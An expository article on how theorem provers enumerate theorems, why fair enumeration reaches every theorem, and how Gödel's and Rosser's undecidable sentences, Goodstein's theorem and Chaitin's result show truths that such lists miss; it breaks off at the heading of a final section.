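# Why theorem provers that enumerate theorems can miss some, and how this compares with Gödel's undecidable sentences

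## How does a program list the theorems of a set of axioms, and which does it reach?

An automated theorem prover is a program that takes a set of assumptions and works out, by fixed rules of logic, what follows from them. Engineers use such programs to check hardware and software, and mathematicians have used them to work on open questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes a famous example, the question of whether every algebra obeying three particular equations is a Boolean algebra, the kind that governs "and", "or" and "not". Robbins, Huntington, Tarski and many of Tarski's students had failed to settle it. In 1997 McCune reported that a prover called EQP had proved that every such algebra is Boolean.

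The most obvious way to build a prover is to start a list with the axioms, apply the rules to them, add the results to the list, and repeat. Jeffrey Uhlmann, a computer scientist at the University of Missouri, calls this bottom-up enumeration. In *A Note on the Incompleteness of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Uhlmann (2023) argued that such a list can leave out theorems of the system it starts from. He said the theorems at risk are those with a proof by cases on a statement that the system can neither prove nor refute, and he compared the gap with the unprovable sentences that the logician Kurt Gödel constructed in 1931. He offered the point as an aid to students' intuition and did not claim that it had great practical or theoretical importance. Whether he is right depends on exactly what such a list contains.

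### Axioms, rules and derivations

A formal language has a set of symbols and a grammar that mechanically determines which strings of them are statements. An axiomatic system takes some of those statements as axioms and adds rules of inference. Each rule allows a statement, the conclusion, to be derived from certain other statements, the premises. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which allows y to be derived from x and x → y ("if x then y").

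A derivation is a finite sequence of statements in which every line is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A statement is a theorem of a system if it is the last line of some derivation in that system, so changing the axioms or rules may change which statements are theorems. A system is consistent if there is no statement x for which both x and ¬x ("not x") are theorems. Consistency matters when reading an enumerator's output because, in classical logic, any statement can be derived from a contradiction, so the list for an inconsistent system would contain every statement in the language.

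Take a system with the axioms p, p → q and q → r, and modus ponens as its only rule. In each round the program tries the rule on every pair of statements it has so far.

| Round | New on the list | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p, p → q, q → r | the axioms |
| 1 | q | p and p → q |
| 2 | r | q and q → r |
| 3 | nothing | every application repeats q or r |

Round 1 has nine ordered pairs to try, and only one fits the rule. The rule cannot use q → r yet because q is not on the list. The program can stop after round 3, because the list is then closed under the rule and no later round could add anything. The system therefore has exactly five theorems, and s is not a theorem because it is not on the finished list. Most interesting systems have infinitely many theorems, so a program listing them never finishes.

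The five theorems do not include p → r, even though it follows logically from p → q and q → r. This is not the enumerator's mistake, because the system contains no derivation of p → r for any program to find. Modus ponens only yields the right-hand side of an implication already derived, and p → r is not the right-hand side of any of them. Deriving it requires adding more logic to the system, for example the axiom r → (p → r), which is an instance of the general pattern x → (y → x). Since the enumerator already has r, modus ponens then yields p → r.

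### Provable, valid and true

The complaint that p → r "surely" follows is about truth rather than derivations. Whatever p, q and r mean, if the three axioms are true, then p → r is true as well. To make this exact for richer languages, logicians use structures. Most of what follows uses first-order logic, which has names, functions, relations and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x", where x ranges over individual objects. A structure supplies a non-empty domain of objects and a meaning for each name, function and relation. A memoir of Gödel in Biographical Memoirs defines a formula as valid if it is true for every assignment of meanings in every non-empty domain. Likewise, a statement is a valid consequence of some axioms if it is true in every structure in which those axioms are true.

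Arithmetic brings in another standard of truth, because there people usually have one particular structure in mind, the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians call this the standard model. A sentence can be true in the standard model without being a valid consequence of the axioms at hand, and a small example shows how. Suppose the axioms are that 0 is not the successor of anything, and that different things have different successors. The ordinary numbers satisfy both. They also satisfy "nothing is its own successor". But now add to the ordinary numbers one extra object whose successor is itself. Both axioms still hold in the enlarged structure, and "nothing is its own successor" has become false. So it is not a valid consequence of the two axioms, and no rules that preserve truth could ever derive it from them. A program listing the theorems of these axioms will leave the sentence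 out for ever, and rightly. (Adding the principle of mathematical induction as a further axiom excludes the stray object and makes the sentence provable.)

Logicians use the word "complete" in two senses that are often confused. A calculus, meaning a set of logical axioms and rules, is complete if it can derive every valid consequence of any axioms. A theory, meaning a set of axioms about some subject, is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. First-order logic has complete calculi, but as a theory with no axioms about any particular subject, it is incomplete. For example, the sentence "there are at least two things" is true in some structures and false in others, so the theory proves neither it nor its negation.

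That sentence is therefore undecidable in pure logic, meaning that pure logic neither proves nor refutes it. Such a sentence need not be deep. An undecidable problem, by contrast, is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. An individual sentence can't be an undecidable problem, because either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer for it.

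The University of Strathclyde's teaching notes *Metatheory, Automation, and Incompleteness* describe a search that looks for a proof of P and a proof of ¬P at the same time and stops when it finds either. If the axioms are consistent and form a complete theory, the search always ends with the right answer. If neither P nor ¬P has a proof, it runs forever. Alan Turing had already observed in 1936 that a machine that lists all provable formulas would decide provability if every formula or its negation were certain to appear in the list.

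### Why a fair enumerator reaches every theorem

Every theorem eventually appears on the infinite list if the enumerator meets a condition that logicians call fairness, which means that it never postpones a possible step forever. A fair enumerator writes down each axiom after finitely many steps, and once all the premises for applying a rule are on the list, it carries out that application after finitely many more. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016), a paper on the design of provers, likewise requires the program to select every possible inference at some step.

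A fair enumerator that has all the axioms and rules of a system lists every theorem of that system. The proof is by induction on the length of derivations.

We can show by induction on the length of derivations that a fair program eventually lists every theorem. A theorem with a one-line derivation is an axiom, so by fairness the program lists it. Now suppose the program lists every theorem with a derivation shorter than n lines, and let t have a derivation of exactly n lines. If t is an axiom, the program lists it as before. Otherwise t follows by some rule from earlier lines of the derivation. Cutting the derivation off at any of those lines leaves a shorter derivation of that line, so by assumption the program lists it. A rule has only finitely many premises, so at some point all of them are on the list. By fairness, the program then applies the rule after finitely many more steps and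 lists t.

Conversely, everything on the list is a theorem, because the program writes down only axioms and the results of applying rules to what it has already written. So the list contains exactly the theorems, and the set of theorems is recursively enumerable, meaning that some program can list it so that each member appears after finitely many steps.

The proof requires only that the theorem have a finite derivation from the program's axioms and rules. It does not depend on the order in which the program works, or on whether the system can settle any particular statement. This matters for Uhlmann's argument because, if a bottom-up list lacks a theorem, either the program is unfair or it has fewer rules than the system to which the theorem belongs.

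### Infinitely many axioms

The proof allowed for infinitely many axioms, and ordinary systems have infinitely many. The pattern x → (y → x) gives one axiom for every choice of statements x and y. A program that tried to write down all the axioms first would never apply any rules.

The remedy is to alternate between adding axioms and applying the rules. The program first needs an order for the axioms. It can list the instances of a pattern by length, since a finite stock of symbols yields only finitely many instances of any given length. In round k it then adds the k-th axiom and applies the rules to everything on the list at that moment. Each round is finite. The procedure is fair because every axiom is eventually added, and any rule application whose premises are on the list at the end of one round takes place in the next. If the toy system above is enlarged by the pattern x → (y → x),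 the axiom r → (p → r) might come fortieth. Since r is already on the list by then, p → r joins it in round 40. Some rules allow infinitely many conclusions from the same premise. For instance, F(t) follows from "everything is F" for any term t. In round k the program draws only the first k of these conclusions, so the round stays finite and each conclusion is eventually drawn.

In 1936, Turing listed proofs one at a time instead of in rounds. He set up the proofs so that a finite sequence of two-way choices determines each one, encoded each sequence as a whole number, and had his machine carry out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on. Only finitely many proofs come before any given proof, and each of them is finite, so the machine eventually reaches it.

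All of this assumes that a program can list the axioms. William Craig proved that any theory whose theorems a program can list also has a set of axioms for which a program can check whether any given statement is an axiom.

### How an unfair program loses a theorem

A program can easily lose fairness by accident. For example, a system might have the axioms A, A → B and N(0), where N(n) might mean "n is a number". Its rules are modus ponens and a rule that derives N(n+1) from N(n). B has a three-line derivation, and a program working in rounds finds it in round 1, together with N(1).

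Suppose the program instead always works on the formula it wrote down most recently. It writes down A, A → B and N(0), then applies the rule for numbers to N(0) and gets N(1). That gives N(2), then N(3), and so on without end. The program never returns to A, so it never prints B. The system has all the rules needed for a very short derivation of B, and the program misses it only because of the order in which it works.

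Everything the program prints is a theorem, but even after a million steps, someone waiting for B also can't tell from the list alone whether B is a theorem the program hasn't printed yet or not a theorem at all.

The program will reach B if it takes the oldest unprocessed statement at every tenth selection and the newest at the other nine. A statement with m older unprocessed statements ahead of it is then selected within about 10(m + 1) selections, however many newer ones are added.

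According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on automated reasoning, putting a calculus into a program always modifies it, so the result is strictly speaking a new calculus, and the programmer has to take care not to lose the properties of the old one. The part of a prover that decides what to do next is called its "search plan". *New results on rewrite-based satisfiability procedures* states that suitable inference rules and a fair search plan together make a complete strategy, and that neither is enough alone. The paper's definition of fairness is looser than the one above, since it lets a prover skip an inference that has become redundant.

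### What Gödel's completeness theorem adds

The guarantee so far covers theorems, meaning statements that have derivations. Depending on the calculus, these may not include every statement that is true whenever the axioms are true, as the toy system's missing p → r shows. In their 1928 logic textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave a calculus for first-order logic and asked whether it yields every formula that is correct in every domain. In his 1929 dissertation, Gödel proved that it does, and he published the result in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) gives his theorem as "Every valid logical expression is provable", or equivalently, every expression is either satisfiable (true in some structure) or refutable (its negation is provable).

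The idea of the proof can be seen with a formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", where ψ contains no further quantifiers. From this formula Gödel built a series of longer and longer finite conditions, starting with ψ(x₀, x₁), then ψ(x₀, x₁) and ψ(x₁, x₂), and so on. He showed that, for each condition, the original formula provably implies that some objects meet it. If one of the conditions can't be satisfied, its negation is provable, because the condition has no quantifiers and earlier logicians had already shown that the rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", are complete. The calculus then refutes the original formula. If every condition can be satisfied, there are only finitely many possible small structures to consider for each one, and Gödel arranged them in a tree in which each structure is connected to its extensions. An infinite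 tree with finitely many branches at each fork must contain an infinite path, and the structures along that path combine into a single structure in which the original formula is true. So the formula is either refutable or satisfiable. Gödel reduced formulas with more complicated quantifiers to this form.

The negation of a valid formula is true in no structure, so it is not satisfiable. It is therefore refutable, which means the valid formula is provable. Gödel also extended the result to countably many formulas at once and to logic with identity, which makes it useful for axioms.

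If a program can list a set of first-order axioms and applies a complete calculus to them in a fair order, it will list every valid consequence of those axioms, each after finitely many steps. If the rules are also sound, meaning that they never lead from truth to falsehood, it will list nothing else. This seems surprising at first, because the program only manipulates symbols, while a valid consequence must hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. There are infinitely many such structures, most of them infinite, and no program could go through them all.

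The theorem does not extend to second-order logic, where one can also quantify over properties and sets of objects, and no program can list exactly the valid formulas of that logic. The theorem also does not guarantee that an enumerator reaches every truth about the natural numbers. Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for those numbers, can neither prove nor refute some sentence that is true in the standard model.

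### Why no one can tell in general that a formula will never appear

A fair enumerator eventually lists every theorem, but if a formula has not appeared yet, a person watching may be unable to tell whether it ever will. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. In 1936, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that no such method exists.

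Church (1936), in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), showed that no algorithm decides which formulas are provable in pure first-order logic. He had recently published a proof that no algorithm decides provability in systems containing a certain amount of arithmetic. He set up such a system by adding a few arithmetical functions and finitely many axioms about them to first-order logic. He then replaced the functions with relations, joined the additional axioms into one long formula, and replaced the special symbols with variables. If U is the resulting long formula and R is what a formula Q of the system becomes after these changes, then Q is provable in the arithmetical system exactly when U → R is provable in pure logic. An algorithm that decided provability in pure logic would therefore also decide it in the arithmetical system, which his earlier result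 rules out. The argument requires the number of additional axioms to be finite, because otherwise they could not be joined into a single formula. Church posed the question in terms of provability, whereas Hilbert and Ackermann had posed it in terms of validity, and he noted that the two versions are equivalent by Gödel's completeness theorem.

For each computing machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints the symbol 0 at some point. He had already shown that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether it ever prints 0. A method for deciding whether any given formula is provable would give us such an algorithm, so that method cannot exist.

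Whatever rule we use to calculate from a formula how many steps to wait for it, some theorem will take longer to appear. Otherwise, we could run the enumerator for that many steps and check the list to decide whether any given formula is provable, which Church and Turing showed is impossible. Individual cases can still be settled. The toy system stopped after listing its five theorems, and a person looking at the system with A, B and N(0) can see that it will never list a statement C that none of its axioms mentions. But no single procedure can handle every case.

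Uhlmann contrasts the bottom-up method with one that examines every proposition and assesses whether the system proves it. If a program finished with each proposition before starting the next, it would get stuck at the first unprovable formula for which the search for a proof never ends. It has to either give each proposition a little more time on each pass or list the derivations themselves, as Turing did.

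### Other ways through the same derivations

Usually people want to prove one particular statement rather than list every theorem, and a program can use that statement to guide its search. A goal-directed prover works backwards from the statement it is to prove. To prove B in the system above, it looks for a rule that would yield B and finds that modus ponens would, given A → B and A. Since A is an axiom, the prover finishes without considering any numbers. The search must still be fair, because a program that follows one endless chain of subgoals can miss a short proof elsewhere.

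Most provers for first-order logic instead search for a refutation. They add the negation of the desired conclusion to the assumptions and try to derive a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives an example in which everything is P or Q, whatever is P is R, and whatever is Q is R, and the program must show that something is R. Deriving everything possible level by level takes 21 lines and produces the same formula six times. A strategy called linear resolution, which always uses the most recent result, reaches the contradiction in eight lines. Always using the most recent result made the search for B fail, but linear resolution can still reach a contradiction whenever there is one, provided that the program also tries the alternative continuations.

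The guarantee for such provers is refutational completeness, which means that if the input is contradictory, the rules can derive a contradiction from it. *Rewriting and Inductive Reasoning* (2024) names superposition, a set of rules specialised for equations, as the system most commonly used in these provers, and superposition is refutationally complete. This property is weaker than listing every consequence. From the single assumption p, the resolution rule on which such provers rely derives nothing, although "p or q" follows. If someone asks whether "p or q" follows, the prover adds its negation, which amounts to ¬p and ¬q, and ¬p contradicts p. A refutation prover can thus confirm any valid consequence it is asked about, but the statements it derives along the way may omit most of them. If the statement is not a consequence, the search may never end, because Church's and Turing's result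 applies to these provers too.

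## How did Gödel show that every such list misses some truths?

A fair program with a complete calculus lists every sentence that is true in all structures that satisfy its axioms. But in 1931 Gödel proved that if a program can list a set of true axioms about the whole numbers, some sentence that is true in the standard model does not follow from them. He constructed such a sentence from a description of the axioms and proof rules. A puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan illustrates the idea without arithmetic.

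### Smullyan's printing machine

The blog post *gödel’s incompleteness illustrated* (2017) retells the puzzle from Smullyan's book on Gödel's theorems. A machine prints strings made from five symbols: P, N, ~ and the two brackets. The norm of a string X is X(X), so the norm of P~ is P~(P~). For any string X, four strings count as sentences:

- P(X) is true if the machine prints X at some point.
- ~P(X) is true if the machine never prints X.
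- PN(X) is true if the machine prints the norm of X at some point.
- ~PN(X) is true if the machine never prints the norm of X.

Suppose that the machine prints only true sentences. Replacing X with ~PN in the last form gives ~PN(~PN), which is true exactly when the machine never prints the norm of ~PN. That norm is ~PN(~PN) itself, so the sentence is true exactly when the machine never prints it. If the machine printed it, the sentence would be false, contrary to the assumption. So the machine never prints it, and the sentence is true. Its opposite, PN(~PN), is false, so the machine never prints that either.

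The sentences ~P(~PN(~PN)) and ~PN(~PN) are both true exactly when the machine never prints ~PN(~PN). Because the machine has no rules of inference, it may print the first without printing the second, and so still print only true sentences. In a real logical system, the rules would turn a proof of one sentence into a proof of the other, so neither would be provable.

Smullyan (1957), in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, introduced the norm as a simpler replacement for the device in Gödel's proof. Forming a norm only requires writing one expression after another, which is much easier to describe formally than Gödel's substitution of an expression into a formula.

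### A program that watches the list

The same argument works for any program that lists statements. Let E be such a program, and suppose everything it lists is true. Let D be a program that runs E and halts if E ever lists the statement "D never halts". Otherwise, D runs forever.

If E listed "D never halts", D would halt, and E would have listed a falsehood. So E never lists it, and since nothing else makes D halt, D runs forever. "D never halts" is therefore a true statement missing from the list. E does not list "D halts" either, because that is false.

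To avoid the circularity of D containing its own text, we build D from a program C that does not refer to itself. C takes the text of any program p as input, runs E, and halts if E lists "p never halts when given its own text". D is C running on the text of C, just as Smullyan's sentence is ~PN applied to ~PN.

The argument assumes nothing about how E works. E may apply its rules in any order, fairly or unfairly, or use no rules at all. With a better search order, the program in the previous section that got stuck on N(1), N(2), N(3) could list the missing theorem B, but no search order will make E list "D never halts" if it lists only truths.

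In *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, a history of the proofs, Smith reports that Stephen Kleene published an argument of this kind in 1936. Kleene showed that no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input. A system that proved only truths, and all the truths of the form "this program halts on every input", would supply such a list.

### Turning derivations into numbers

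The statements on E's list were about programs, but the axioms of arithmetic are about whole numbers, so Gödel had to show that a statement about derivations can be rewritten as a statement about whole numbers.

Gödel began by giving every string of symbols a number. Tourlakis (2018), in *Supplementary Notes on Gödel's Incompleteness*, uses a simple method: he numbers the seventeen symbols of his language from 1 to 17 and reads each string as a number in base 18. The symbol 0 has the value 13 and the symbol = has the value 6, so the string 0=0 becomes 13 × 18² + 6 × 18 + 13, which is 4333. He codes whole derivations the same way in base 19, using one more symbol to separate the lines. Gödel used products of powers of primes, which Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, considers needlessly roundabout.

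Let F be a consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven axioms about 0, successor, addition and multiplication. These axioms are too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y, but they settle every calculation with particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. Gödel's proof needs little more.

A program can check whether the number m codes a derivation in F of the sentence with code n. It splits m into lines, checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and compares the last line with n. Gödel had no computers and set out the check in 45 stages. A formula of arithmetic, Prf(m, n), expresses that m codes such a derivation. F proves Prf(m, n) when this is true and ¬Prf(m, n) when it is false. According to Smith, Gödel only sketched this step in 1931, for a system far stronger than Robinson's.

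Prov(n) stands for "there is an x such that Prf(x, n)", which means that n codes a theorem of F. The code of a sentence A is written ⌜A⌝. If A is a theorem, some number codes its derivation, and F can check that number and prove Prov(⌜A⌝). If A is not a theorem, F can rule out 0, 1, 2 and so on one at a time, but these checks never add up to a proof that no number codes a derivation of A. Similarly, someone watching an enumerator's list can see when a formula appears, but can't conclude from the entries so far that it never will.

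### The sentence G

Gödel next found a sentence that is equivalent in F to a statement about its own code. The general result behind this step is now called the diagonal lemma. For any formula B(y) with one free variable, there is a sentence S such that F proves S ↔ B(⌜S⌝), where ↔ means "if and only if".

To construct S, let sub(m, n) be the code of the sentence that results from replacing the variable with the number n in the formula with code m. Let p be the code of the formula B(sub(y, y)), and let S be the sentence B(sub(p, p)). S results from putting p into the formula with code p, so sub(p, p) is the code of S. This calculation can be done in F, so F proves that sub(p, p) = ⌜S⌝, and therefore that S ↔ B(⌜S⌝).

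Taking ¬Prov(y) as the formula B(y) gives a sentence G for which

F proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose G is a theorem of F. Then F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), because it can check the number that codes G's derivation. But F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), because that follows from G. This makes F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G is not a theorem.

No ordinary number codes a derivation of G, so ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is true in the standard model, the ordinary numbers. Robinson's axioms are also true there, and they prove that ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is equivalent to G, so G is true in the standard model too.

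Popular accounts often describe G as a sentence that says "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against taking this too literally. The proof needs only that G and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) provably have the same truth value. G is an ordinary, if extremely long, statement that no whole number has a certain arithmetical property.

The diagonal lemma also explains why any such list must miss some truths. Suppose some formula True(y) held of exactly the codes of sentences true in the standard model. Applied to ¬True(y), the lemma would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible, so no such formula exists. But there is a formula for provability, Prov(y). The true sentences and the theorems are therefore different sets, and if every theorem is true, some truth is not a theorem. Gödel gave this argument in lectures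 at Princeton in 1934, and Alfred Tarski had separately published the result about truth in 1933. In a letter that Smith quotes, Gödel called the undefinability of truth the "true reason" for undecidable sentences.

### Why the negation of G needs more, and how Rosser fixed it

If everything F proves is true, then F does not prove ¬G, because ¬G is false. Gödel wanted a result that did not rely on the notion of truth, which many logicians then distrusted. But F's consistency alone is not enough to show that F does not prove ¬G.

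Suppose F proves ¬G. Then it proves Prov(⌜G⌝), meaning that some number codes a derivation of G. Since F is consistent, G has no derivation, so F also proves that 0 does not code one, that 1 does not code one, and so on for every number. This is strange, but it does not make F inconsistent, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of these refutations.

A consistent system can prove that some number has a property while refuting this for each particular number. If F is consistent, adding ¬G as an axiom gives such a system. The new system is consistent because a contradiction derived from ¬G would amount to a proof of G, which F does not have. It proves that some number codes an F-derivation of G, but it also refutes this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gödel excluded such systems by assuming ω-consistency, which means that a system never proves "there is an x with property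 A" while also refuting A for every particular number.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for this assumption by changing the formula. Rosser's version, RProv(n), is true if some number codes a derivation of the sentence with code n and no smaller number codes a derivation of its negation. In a consistent system, the same sentences satisfy both formulas, namely the theorems, but F can prove different things about the two formulas. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R such that F proves R ↔ ¬RProv(⌜R⌝).

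Suppose F is consistent and proves R, and let m code the derivation. Then no number codes a derivation of ¬R, and F can confirm this for each number below m. So F proves RProv(⌜R⌝), from which ¬R follows. F therefore proves both R and ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.

Suppose F proves ¬R, and k codes the derivation. No number codes a derivation of R, and F can prove this for each number up to k. F also proves that every number is either at most k or greater than k. Any number coding a derivation of R must therefore be greater than k, so k is a smaller number coding a derivation of ¬R. F thus proves ¬RProv(⌜R⌝), from which R follows, and F is again inconsistent.

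Rosser compares the two derivations instead of asking whether one of them exists among the infinitely many numbers, so both halves now need only finitely many checks. A consistent F that includes Robinson arithmetic therefore neither proves nor refutes R.

### Which systems the theorem covers

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in Rosser's form, applies to any consistent system that contains some arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. If any one of these conditions is missing, a system can be complete.

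An inconsistent system proves everything. If every sentence true in the standard model is an axiom, the system is consistent and complete, but no program can list its theorems. The theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication is complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. Tarski later showed the same for Euclidean geometry and for the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. The real numbers include the whole numbers, but their theory can still be complete because none of its formulas picks out the whole numbers from the rest.

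The theorem requires little arithmetic, and Robinson's seven axioms are enough. The system need not be about numbers, as long as it can prove translations of those axioms into its language. Set theory qualifies, and so does every consistent system that extends it and whose theorems a program can list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the theorem also applies to systems with intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic because it does not accept excluded middle. Whether a system has a Gödel sentence therefore does not depend on whether it allows proof by cases.

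Gödel could not state the theorem this generally in 1931, because nobody had yet defined a mechanical procedure. He proved it for one system and its extensions by suitable sets of axioms. The definitions of computability that he, Church and Turing gave in the following years made it possible to state it for any system whose theorems a program can list.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence Con(F), defined as ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), which means that F is consistent. The proof above that G is not a theorem if F is consistent uses only elementary reasoning about finite strings. If F contains somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's axioms provide, it can reproduce that reasoning, so it proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G by modus ponens, so a consistent F does not prove Con(F). Other systems may prove Con(F). For example, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic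 is consistent.

### Why adding G as an axiom does not help

Adding the true sentence G to the axioms of F gives a new system, F₁, which proves G. F₁ still contains arithmetic, and a program can still list its theorems. If F proves only truths, then so does F₁, because G is true. F₁ is therefore consistent. (Assuming only that F is consistent would not be enough, since a consistent F might prove ¬G.) So F₁ has its own Gödel sentence, G₁, which it does not prove.

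The same thing happens with programs. Let E₁ list everything that E lists and also "D never halts". This creates no conflict, because D checks only E's list. But we can build a new program D₁ that checks E₁'s list, and E₁ never lists "D₁ never halts". Adding G, G₁, G₂ and all their successors does not help either. As long as a program can list all these additions, the enlarged system satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so it misses another truth.

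This distinguishes Gödel's incompleteness from the ordinary kind. Pure logic does not settle "there are at least two things", but we can settle it by adding it or its negation as an axiom. If we remove an axiom from a complete theory, we can make the theory complete again by putting the axiom back. But adding axioms that a program can list never makes a system containing arithmetic both complete and consistent. Tourlakis uses the same fact to show that each such system misses infinitely many truths. If it missed only finitely many, adding them as axioms would produce a complete list of the truths of arithmetic, which no program can produce.

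The missing truth is also easy to find, because a program could turn the text of E into the text of D by routine editing. The American logician Emil Post generalized this idea in 1944 in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*. He called a set "creative" if a program can list its members, but any program that lists only things outside the set misses at least one, which can be computed from that program's text.

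The programs that halt when given their own text form a creative set. A program can list them by running every program on its own text, a few steps at a time, and writing down each one that halts. The complement of this set contains the programs that never halt on their own text. Take any program W that lists only members of the complement, and let q be the program that, given a text p, runs W and halts exactly when W lists p. If W listed q, then q would halt on its own text and so would not belong to the complement. So W does not list q, which means that q never halts on its own text and is a member of the complement that W misses. We can compute q from the text of W. Later logicians called sets with this property "productive".

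Post reached the main idea in 1920 and 1921, ten years before Gödel, but did not publish it then. In a 1941 paper, quoted in the magazine Inference, he concluded that "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". The proof depends on knowing that the machine lists only truths, because D might well halt if E listed a falsehood. The procedure gives people no obvious advantage over machines, since a program can also turn E into E₁, and then E₁ into the next one. That program is itself a single lister, so it also misses a truth.

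### A missing truth that is not about proofs

G is a sentence about numbers, but it is interesting only because it encodes a statement about derivations. More ordinary mathematical statements can also be missing from such a list, including one about a sequence that the English mathematician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944.

To construct a Goodstein sequence, choose a starting number and write it in base 2, with any exponents also written in base 2. Then replace every 2 with 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3 gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, where the sequence stops. The sequence starting from 4 begins like this:

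| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. His proof replaces the base with ω, the first infinite ordinal, as the last column shows. Ordinals are numbers that continue counting beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Changing the base has no effect on the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the process ends. For the starting number 4, the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

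In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic does not prove Goodstein's theorem. The number of steps a Goodstein sequence takes to reach 0, as a function of its starting number, grows faster than any computable function that Peano arithmetic can prove gives an answer for every input. Peano arithmetic still proves, for each particular starting number, that the sequence reaches 0, because a finite calculation shows it.

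A fair enumerator for Peano arithmetic therefore never lists Goodstein's theorem, while one for standard set theory does, because Goodstein's argument about ordinals can be formalized in set theory. The theorem is true, and it is unprovable only relative to the weaker axioms. Likewise, each Gödel sentence is unprovable only relative to the axioms it was constructed for.

### How many truths are missing?

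The missing truths could still be rare, even though there are infinitely many of them. In 1974, Gregory Chaitin published a proof that gives one family of sentences in which the system misses almost every sentence. For a string x, let H(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Only finitely many programs are at most m bits long, so the sentence "H(x) > m" is true for all but finitely many strings x.

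If a system proves only truths, we can write a program that lists its theorems until it finds one of the form "H(x) > m", then prints x. Storing m in the program takes about as many bits as m has binary digits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large m the whole program is shorter than m bits. If it found such a theorem, it would print x, so H(x) would be less than m and the theorem would be false. The system therefore proves none of these sentences once m is large enough, although for each m nearly all of them are true.

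In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to extend this to all sentences. They scored each sentence by subtracting its length from the length of the shortest program that prints it, and argued that any one system's theorems all score below a fixed bound. The share of strings that score this low shrinks toward zero as the strings get longer. They concluded that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above some positive number.

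Their calculation, however, measures shares among all strings of n symbols, including those that aren't sentences. If one counts only sentences, the first claim is false. For every sentence φ, the sentence "0 = 0 or φ" is a theorem only a few symbols longer than φ. The number of sentences can't keep growing fast enough with length for the share of these trivial theorems to shrink to zero. So their result doesn't show that a long true sentence chosen at random is almost certainly unprovable. Chaitin's family still illustrates how extensive the gap can be, but it doesn't show how often mathematicians will run into it.

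### Machine-checked proofs of the theorems

Gödel's argument involves a great deal of coding, and logicians have long wanted a computer to check it. Natarajan Shankar began this work in 1986, and several others followed. Most recently, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes proofs of both incompleteness theorems in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. Earlier computer-checked proofs of the second theorem either took some of the necessary facts as axioms or used finite sets in place of numbers. As far as Saitou and Noguchi know, theirs is the first full development to work entirely within arithmetic.

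The hardest part is showing that F can reproduce reasoning about its own derivations. A direct proof would require writing a formal derivation in a system that is itself defined inside Lean, and the second theorem adds another level. Saitou and Noguchi avoid most of this work by using Gödel's completeness theorem. They show that the required sentence is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and completeness then guarantees a derivation. Their development also includes Rosser's version, which assumes only consistency, and a version for any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of induction and whose axioms a program can list. They checked that Peano arithmetic meets these conditions.

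AI did not contribute to the proofs of the incompleteness theorems. Both were complete on 4 September 2024, when the code contained nothing generated by AI. The code still contained none in April 2025, when Saitou and Noguchi finished a related theorem of Robert Solovay's about the general laws that provability obeys. They later used AI for some of the proofs in modal logic and provability logic, the branch of logic that studies those laws.

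The Lean development also includes a finite variant of G, which replaces "no number codes a derivation of this sentence" with "no number below N codes a derivation of this sentence", where N is an enormous number. If this sentence had a derivation with a code below N, it would be false, so a system that proves only truths has no such derivation. The sentence is therefore true, and the system can prove it by checking every number below N. But every derivation of it has a code of at least N. Since a derivation with n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ in the development's coding scheme, N can be chosen so large that nobody could ever write a derivation down, and a fair enumerator would list the sentence too late for anyone to see it.

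## Can a theorem be proved from a statement that is never settled?

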